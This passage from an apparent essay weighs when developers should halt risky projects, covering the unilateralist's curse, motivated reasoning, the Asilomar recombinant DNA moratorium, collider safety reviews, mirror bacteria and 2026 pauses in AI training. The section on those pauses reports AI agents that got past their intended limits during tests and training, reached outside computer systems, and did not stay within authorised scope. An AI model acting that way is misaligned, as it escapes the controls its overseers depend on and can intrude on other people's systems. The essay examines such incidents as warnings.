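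People who disagree this much about the risk may still agree about what to do. By the stopping threshold, someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should stop if disaster would be more than four times as bad as success would be good, and someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent should stop if disaster would be more than about 830 times as bad. If the ratio is between those two figures, they would give a developer opposite advice. But anyone who gives great weight to future generations could easily put the ratio above both, and would then favour stopping on either forecast. Many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying justified the same policy as a 25 per cent chance.

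### When any one person can go ahead

In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm and might provide "a touch of home". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each start a project without the others' agreement, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and he is likely to have overestimated its value. A harmful project can therefore go ahead even if everyone means well. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because he made the highest estimate.

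In their model, a project has a true value V, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V independently. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each person goes ahead if his own estimate is above zero. If V is −1, a person goes ahead by mistake when his error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. He correctly holds back the other 84 per cent of the time, so the probability that at least one of the N goes ahead is

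1 − 0.841ᴺ.

The chance of a mistake rises from about 50 per cent with four judges to 58 per cent with five, because the group acts on the highest estimate. Adding judges would make the group more reliable if it acted on the average estimate instead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One of the three ways they suggest to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning and try to agree. This may take too long, and the information is sometimes dangerous. People can also talk for weeks without agreeing, as the forecasting project showed.

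Alternatively, each person can correct his own estimate, as a careful bidder offers less than he thinks an item is worth. He asks what the project is probably worth if he is the most optimistic person in the group, because only then does his decision make a difference. In the model, a person deciding alone should act if his estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if his estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. These thresholds assume that the true values of projects also follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, that errors are independent, and that everybody knows all this and follows the same rule.

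If four people use the threshold of 1, the chance that somebody starts a project with a value of −1 falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, but a good project with a value of +1 goes ahead about 94 per cent of the time instead of almost always. If just one of the four uses this threshold, the chance that the bad project goes ahead falls only to 42 per cent.

The third way is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what they do. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". People can obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and follow that result. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though it would not protect anyone from that person's mistakes.

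The result of a vote may depend on who is allowed to vote. If only people who could carry out the project can vote, the vote excludes those who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among companies that build advanced AI would have this fault, and would also exclude nearly everyone the technology might kill.

### Institutions and mavericks

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, even if other researchers would not, because many later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. An entrepreneur may likewise be right to try an idea most people think is worthless. Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most where society lacks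 such safeguards, which is likely for small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated activities and new technologies. He places future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the broader objection that fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage initiative. It lists people who did a great deal of good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. Critics should therefore point to specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone.

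Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have made history go better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of initiative. Neither reply shows that the principle would do more good than harm now.

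The historical examples are weaker evidence for a developer whose project might kill everybody. Tubman and Schindler broke the law to save people from slavery and murder, at great risk to themselves. The essay also names Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. He did good by going against the system, but he did it by holding back from a step that might have led to nuclear war.

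A commenter on the essay pointed out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. If officials kept quiet about Vietnam to protect themselves, their silence doesn't show that they thought a leak would be harmful. Similarly, the fact that other researchers weren't trying to build AGI when Goertzel was is weak evidence of danger if they held back because they thought it was impossible.

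### Who should give way

The model works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If five people each have a veto over a project with a value of +1, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again 58 per cent. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each veto resolutions in this way. Under the principle, a lone critic should therefore sometimes give way, but only if she can stop the project by herself, as a regulator or the only supplier of an essential part might.

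A critic cannot veto a project by arguing against it or refusing to join. The slogan about defying in thought gives her a reason to keep disagreeing, because a group cannot learn from dissenters it has silenced. Goertzel could continue OpenCog without his critics' agreement, and they could not stop him. The principle therefore gave him a reason to hesitate, but his critics had no reason under it to keep quiet. Nobody counted how many competent people had judged the project harmful, so we don't know how strong his reason to hesitate was.

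The principle does not require a developer to carry on just because he wants to stop while his rivals continue. If they can build the technology without him, his stopping does not block it. The principle would count against stopping only if his contribution were indispensable and most other competent judges thought the project was good. He should be careful about counting his rivals among those judges, since companies in a race may continue for reasons unrelated to safety.

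When a developer can launch a system alone and a regulator can block it alone, the principle asks both to be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. If the developer and the regulator are about equally likely to be wrong, this usually favours the regulator, because a block is easier to reverse than extinction.

### The developer's stake in the answer

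The unilateralist's curse arises even when nobody's estimates are biased, but a developer's estimates probably are. He may earn money and admiration by continuing, and stopping may mean admitting he spent years on something he should not have built. If such interests raise each person's estimate by half a standard deviation, then in the example with four people and a value of −1, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

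Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where people's wishes influence how they judge evidence. In a study Ziva Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious. Kunda did not assign people to drink coffee, so the heavy drinkers may have differed from the light drinkers in other ways.

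Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided that problem in 1995 by randomly assigning people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a real case about a road accident. Both sides read the same testimony and could earn money by correctly predicting what a judge had awarded. When participants learned their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants'. The gap was about $7,000 when they learned their roles afterwards. So a small stake held for less than an hour changed how people read the evidence, despite the reward for accuracy. In later work, telling people about the bias did not remove it, but making them list the weaknesses in their own case greatly reduced it.

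People are also more willing to continue a project when they have already spent time or money on it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend $1 million to finish a plane when a competitor already had a better one. Of those told that the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 85 per cent said yes, compared with 17 per cent when the question mentioned no earlier spending. The decisions were imaginary and the participants had nothing at stake, but a developer who has spent his career on a technology seems likely to feel more pressure to continue.

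In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which argued that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he began to revise his estimate of when AI would reach human level. He had thought it was decades to centuries away, but by 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years.

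Bengio writes that accepting the danger was painful because it meant questioning the value of his work and his belief that he was doing good. He thinks people naturally push such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. (He denies telling the BBC, as a headline claimed, that he felt "lost" over his life's work.) He was recalling this after he had changed his mind, and self-interest may not explain all of his earlier calm. Russell's argument was available to him for years, but he changed his mind when he saw what the systems could do, much as the sceptical forecasters said they themselves would. That was partly a reasonable response to new evidence about timing. But while he believed the danger was far off, he also didn't have to ask whether he should change his work, and he now thinks he was wrong to ignore the risks.

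He stayed in the field. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he argued for building AI that helps people understand the world without acting as an agent in it. Changing direction is easier than abandoning one's expertise, so a developer who thinks he can only continue or quit may resist the evidence more than he needs to.

Bengio warns that people on both sides, including himself, may be biased in their own favour. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's results argued that worried researchers have the larger stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. A superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from one in a thousand to 2 per cent. The worried researchers' stake is a good reason to discount their confidence somewhat, but the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a developer who expects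 to cure disease or end poverty. That developer would be just as important if right, and often has a salary and shares in the company as well.

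## How developers have responded to warnings

A few developers have stopped despite a strong interest in carrying on. In June 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and urged him to drop an experiment. Janet Mertz, who worked in Berg's laboratory, had described the project in a summer course she was taking with Pollack at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. She planned to attach the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, to a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside the bacterium *E. coli*, and then put the combined molecule into the bacteria. Nobody had yet done such an experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

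### A tumour virus in gut bacteria

*E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the altered bacteria would escape from the laboratory and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. This was an argument, since it described how the harm would happen, but he had no evidence that SV40 causes cancer in humans and no estimate of how easily the bacteria would spread, so much of his alarm was intuition. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* proposing that scientists should not do a dangerous experiment if it "doesn't need to be done" (partly reprinted in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Pollack and Cobb, 2022). They never sent it because they feared that James Watson, the laboratory's director, would retaliate.

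Berg listened politely but saw no reason for alarm, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and some early batches of polio vaccine had contained it by accident, apparently without harming anyone. This was good evidence about the virus but weaker evidence about bacteria that might carry its genes in someone's gut for years. Berg also thought the experiment could help explain cancer. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes him as indignant at Pollack's call.

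Berg nevertheless gave way over the following months. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how his laboratory joined the viral and bacterial DNA in October 1971 but never put the hybrid into a cell. That winter, after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg suspended the work, and early in 1972 he assured Pollack that his laboratory would not try to clone SV40 in *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg had never planned to put the hybrids into bacteria, but doing so was the purpose of Mertz's project.

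Berg stopped because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, although Pollack had not persuaded him that disaster was likely. The experiment could have gone ahead under Goertzel's condition for stopping. Berg could not have demanded such certainty of all his work, but he was giving up only one experiment and could study the virus in other ways. The benefit he lost was small compared with an epidemic of cancer, so even a low probability of harm justified stopping.

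Mertz stopped for a different reason. She had already worried that genetic engineering would lead to the manipulation of people, and she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". She thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a much easier way to join DNA, using an enzyme that leaves sticky ends where it cuts. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put her new hybrids into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them because of the danger.

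Mertz's decision meant giving up a chance to be the first person to clone a gene. The biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used the method she and Davis had published and succeeded in March 1973. A student from Berg's laboratory then helped them clone frog DNA without Berg's knowledge. A defender of the replaceability argument could say that Mertz gave up the credit without stopping the technology. But Cohen and Boyer did not use a tumour virus, so she and Berg may well have prevented the experiment Pollack feared, at least for some years.

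### Turning the worry into questions

After Cohen and Boyer's success, almost any competent laboratory could do such experiments. Scientists kept telephoning Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that many had not thought about the danger. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer. Many scientists protested, but everyone seems to have complied. The letter reduced the unilateralist's curse, because the decision no longer depended on the most optimistic laboratory.

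Berg and his colleagues had promised a conference to decide when research could resume. More than 140 scientists came to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975. They concluded that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that estimates of the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It recommended stronger precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and revising them as people learned more. Ordinary good practice was enough for the lowest risks, while the highest required laboratories with airlocks, filtered air and showers at the exit. The statement also recommended that scientists postpone cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

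The participants also turned the worry into research questions about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them, and whether they can infect animals with the genes they carry. Molecular biologists did not usually do this kind of research and did not know what the altered bacteria would do in a person's gut, so the statement urged them to work with specialists in infection and ecology.

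Engineers could improve the answers to some of these questions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, issued rules that required weakened strains for certain experiments. On average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Ten millilitres of a dense culture may contain ten billion bacteria, so spilling that much could still leave about a hundred survivors, and laboratories also needed physical barriers. But the weakened strains reduced the danger even if Pollack was right about what the genes would do.

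In 1979 government scientists tested something close to his original fear. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* in a maximum-security laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria that carried a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals. The hybrid molecule Berg's laboratory made in 1971 also turned out to be unable to multiply in *E. coli*, because the researchers had cut the bacterial part at a point it needed for multiplying.

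By February 1978, Berg could count more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and no sign of harm. If each study had a probability p of causing visible harm, the chance that 250 studies would cause none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent when p is 1.2 per cent. The record was good evidence against a risk of several per cent per study, but it could not rule out a risk of one in a thousand. NIH relaxed its rules at the end of that year and again in 1980. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. He concedes that the people who judged from "intuition and expertise" that there was no danger were right.

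In 2007 he said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data and it was sensible to be prudent. That seems fair, because the moratorium lasted about seven months and a decision to pause can be good even if the pause turns out to be unnecessary. Watson, however, came to think he had been a "jackass" to sign the 1974 letter, and called the moratorium a silly emotional response.

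At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale made a version of the argument that delay kills people, saying that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg told the same meeting that ignoring the hazards would be playing Russian roulette with the welfare of people who depended on scientists' judgement. Around that time, he tested his staff for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed. Nobody was ill, which supported his first reply to Pollack, but the virus had clearly been getting out of the test tubes.

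Most of the people who judged the risk at Asilomar wanted to do the research. Alex Capron, a law professor, told them that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" and that they were not competent to make it. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon took up that decision itself, halting some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board that included a nun, an engineer and a community activist heard over 100 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the work continue under rules much like NIH's. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation of this kind enabled the Boston area's biotechnology industry. This is only one city, but it counts against the assumption that ordinary people would ban any research they were allowed to judge.

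### A fear that physicists answered

When people feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, physicists replied with calculations and did not stop. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's question about whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, due to start the next year at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it could not, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of themselves. He thought this implausible too. Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked a committee of physicists to report on the danger. Its members included Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of the experiments that would use the collider.

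The committee thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster, but it also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused collisions like those in the collider on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. As with the 250 DNA studies, a long safe record sets a ceiling on the risk. If the equivalent of n experiments have already occurred naturally without disaster, the ceiling is about 3/n per experiment. According to AI Impacts, the committee's ceilings ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on its assumptions. Another group of physicists used the number of exploding stars to set a ceiling of two in 100 million, which they called safe.

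The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because people could have lived to see the Moon destroyed. The committee also considered whether the collider could trigger a collapse of empty space. It cited earlier work that put the probability below 2 in 10³⁶, on the grounds that countless cosmic-ray collisions had not triggered one. AI Impacts doubts this figure because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued, nobody would have survived to see a collapse.

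The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the level of risk his colleagues were willing to call safe. In a world of six billion people, a two in 100 million risk of killing everyone amounts to 120 deaths on average. Kent pointed out that nobody would have allowed the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, for example through radiation. He proposed, based on regulators' radiation limits, that the risk of extinction should be no more than one in 10¹⁵ a year, or one in 10²² if future generations count.

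Kent's 120 deaths are the most that the evidence from exploding stars allowed, and the true figure may be far lower. But the physicists had called that maximum safe, and he was right to object. The chance that a safety argument is wrong is much larger than Kent's own limit of one in 10¹⁵. If the limit applied to the developer's total estimate of the risk, including the chance of such an error, it would prohibit almost any experiment for which someone had described a way to destroy the world. Kent's advice about procedure is easier to follow. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk in advance, and experts with no stake in an experiment to check whether it met the limit.

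The Brookhaven committee first described its results as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In the final version, it said it did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. This was more honest, but it left that decision to somebody else, and the collider started on schedule in 2000.

After discussing the question with colleagues, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero thought many of them cared more about the effect on public opinion than about presenting the facts with complete objectivity. He suggested appointing two teams of experts, one to assess the danger and one to try as hard as it could to prove that the experiment was dangerous. This would not remove argument error, since both teams might share the same false theory, but at least someone would have the job of looking for mistakes.

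CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, faced the same fears about its Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008. Four of the five physicists who wrote its main safety review worked there, though a committee of outside physicists endorsed their report. One objection to the argument that the Earth has survived cosmic rays was that the particles they make usually fly straight through it, while a collider might produce slow ones that stay. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might leave before doing any harm. This was a real gap in the argument, and the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano filled it by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars should not have survived as long as they have.

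In 2008 two opponents also sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, but the judge dismissed the case because the court had no jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the remaining plaintiff had shown only a speculative fear of harm and so had no right to sue. Neither court decided whether the physics was correct, and no court or other outside body ever set a limit on the risk CERN could take.

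In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) defends the physicists against a writer who wanted to close the collider because of dangers that nobody had thought of. He compares this with shooting a suspect who shows no sign of ill intent because "you never know". He is right that such an argument could forbid anything. But he also says that probabilities can guide action only when they are based on well-established principles and data about how often things happen. New technologies have no such data, so by this standard developers could not estimate safety any more than critics could estimate danger. The collider physicists had a stronger case because they considered a specific danger and found that natural events resembling the experiment had occurred on the Moon for billions of years without doing damage. AGI developers have no comparable record for superhuman machines.

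### Mirror life

Researchers who had worked towards mirror life have come closest to stopping because of an argument. In living things, the amino acids in proteins are nearly all left-handed and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the mirror images of these molecules. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some researchers hoped eventually to build a mirror cell.

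In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria might escape all these defences, find enough nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and spread through people, animals, plants and soil. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the evidence for each step. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, summarises the fear as devastating microbes against which people have no defence.

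Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell. She changed direction after studying the risks, before any accident had happened. Her work had put her in a good position to find flaws in the argument. Goertzel had said he would do the same if somebody gave him the right kind of argument, though Adamala did not need to be shown that destruction was more likely than not.

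The argument also drew on knowledge that the people trying to build mirror cells did not have. Specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease helped write it, and they could say what a mirror bacterium might do once it existed.

Nobody can safely test the whole argument against mirror bacteria, because the decisive experiment would be to make one. Scientists can test parts of it, such as how immune systems respond to mirror-image proteins, and experiments have found that some of these proteins provoke only weak responses. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argued that people should not create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Under this recommendation, developers bear the burden of proof, but they also know what sort of evidence would change it.

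Some scientists disagree about how much research to stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended work on mirror molecules and regards mirror organisms as a distant prospect. The warning exempted mirror-image medicines. The hard cases lie between those medicines and mirror organisms. For example, a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would make such medicines easier to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer. People who oppose creating mirror cells therefore still have to decide how much of the research leading toward them is safe.

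The scientists who signed the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Adamala could change direction without losing a product or letting a rival win immediately, so her decision does not show that a developer would accept the same argument a month before success. The warning has no legal force, so whether the restraint lasts will depend on funders, governments and scientists who did not sign it.

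### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some AI training in 2026 only after their AI agents, during tests or training, had got past their intended limits and reached outside computer systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks.

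In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

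Critics had argued for many years that capable AI systems might escape control, but the companies kept training them. Events were therefore the immediate cause of the pause, although the arguments may have helped people see why those events mattered. Even when an agent does something unauthorised for a mundane reason, the incident can show that the barriers around it are too weak. The companies needed only to see that their safeguards had failed in order to pause, even if they did not believe that their work would destroy the world. Any company whose systems had intruded on other people's computers would also have had legal and commercial reasons to act.

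These pauses give some support to Goertzel's expectation that early systems would provide a warning. The developers noticed trouble while it was still survivable, and they responded. But OpenAI had another incident within a month of restarting its largest run. A warning helps only if the developer uses it to fix the problem, and a two-week pause may be too short to find out what the problem is.

OpenAI also decides for itself when it has enough safeguards to resume. It would be more demanding to require a safety case first, as the company has proposed for frontier training. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Outsiders can inspect the argument and say which step they doubt, so the developer has to provide the kind of reasoning that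 Goertzel demanded from his critics.

A safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record must be safe anyway. AI developers who had to write a safety case before training would have a further difficulty, because the system would not exist yet and they would have to argue from weaker ones. This is a good reason to train in stages and revise the case at each stage, much as the scientists at Asilomar proposed to revise their precautions. Training in stages would not help if a single stage produced a system that nobody could stop.

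### The price of a pause

Stopping was easiest for Berg and Adamala because they stopped early and had other research to turn to. It was harder for Brookhaven, which had already built its collider, and it is harder for AI companies, which have investors, customers and rivals. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is easy to change, and that by the time they can see them, it has become hard to change. A developer who waits for conclusive evidence is therefore likely to get it when stopping is hardest.

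The moratorium of 1974 also required little sacrifice because it covered only a few types of experiment, and everyone knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. Berg thinks it gained the public's trust because the warning came from the scientists who had the most to lose by it, and because they acted before a permanent opposition had formed. He doubts that the same method would work for issues that involve large commercial interests or deep moral disagreements, and AI involves both.

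Commercial interests put pressure on the recombinant DNA rules within a few years. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. Yi describes how a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. The rules held as well as they did partly because most laboratories relied on NIH money. Scientists could lose that money if they ignored the rules, so they had a reason to comply even if they thought Berg was wrong.

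Pauses have achieved less when no lasting authority backed them. In 2012, after two laboratories had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, about 40 virologists announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting about a year. The American government stopped funding some similar research in 2014 and lifted that ban in 2017. Pollack and Cobb complain that the problems keep returning because nobody has overall authority to decide whether such research is safe and needed.

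There is even less control over Active SETI, which means sending messages to possible alien civilisations. Critics fear that the messages could attract hostile ones, and since about 2005 they have asked for wider consultation before anyone sends more. In 2007 a committee of astronomers drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send messages. The astronomers never adopted it, and a group with a suitable transmitter can still send messages on its own.

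### What a clean record can show

None of these technologies has destroyed the world, but a safe outcome is often only weak evidence against a warning of small or moderate risk. Suppose critics say a project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, its developers say it has none, and a bystander thinks each side is equally likely to be right. If the project goes ahead and nothing happens, the bystander should still give the critics a 47 per cent chance of being right, because they expected that outcome with a probability of 0.9 and the developers with a probability of 1. If four separate projects each carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance that all four would turn out well would be about 66 per cent.

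The recombinant DNA record is much stronger, because scientists have done so many experiments and an outbreak would have left survivors to report it. But scientists began with weakened bacteria and put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The record shows that the research is fairly safe the way people have done it. It can't show by itself what would have happened if everybody had ignored Pollack in 1971. The later experiments on mice are better evidence about that.

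There is no record for mirror life, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium. If the restraint lasts and nobody makes one, people may eventually say the warning was exaggerated, whether or not it was.

The choice of cases also matters. Developers have sometimes paused and then resumed something harmful, whereas people remember Asilomar as the time when scientists worried too much. In 1925, the American manufacturer of a lead additive for petrol suspended sales after workers who made it had died of poisoning. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers over several months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might do harm and asked for further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and the further study was left largely to the industry. Lead from car exhausts damaged the health of children and adults around the world for decades.
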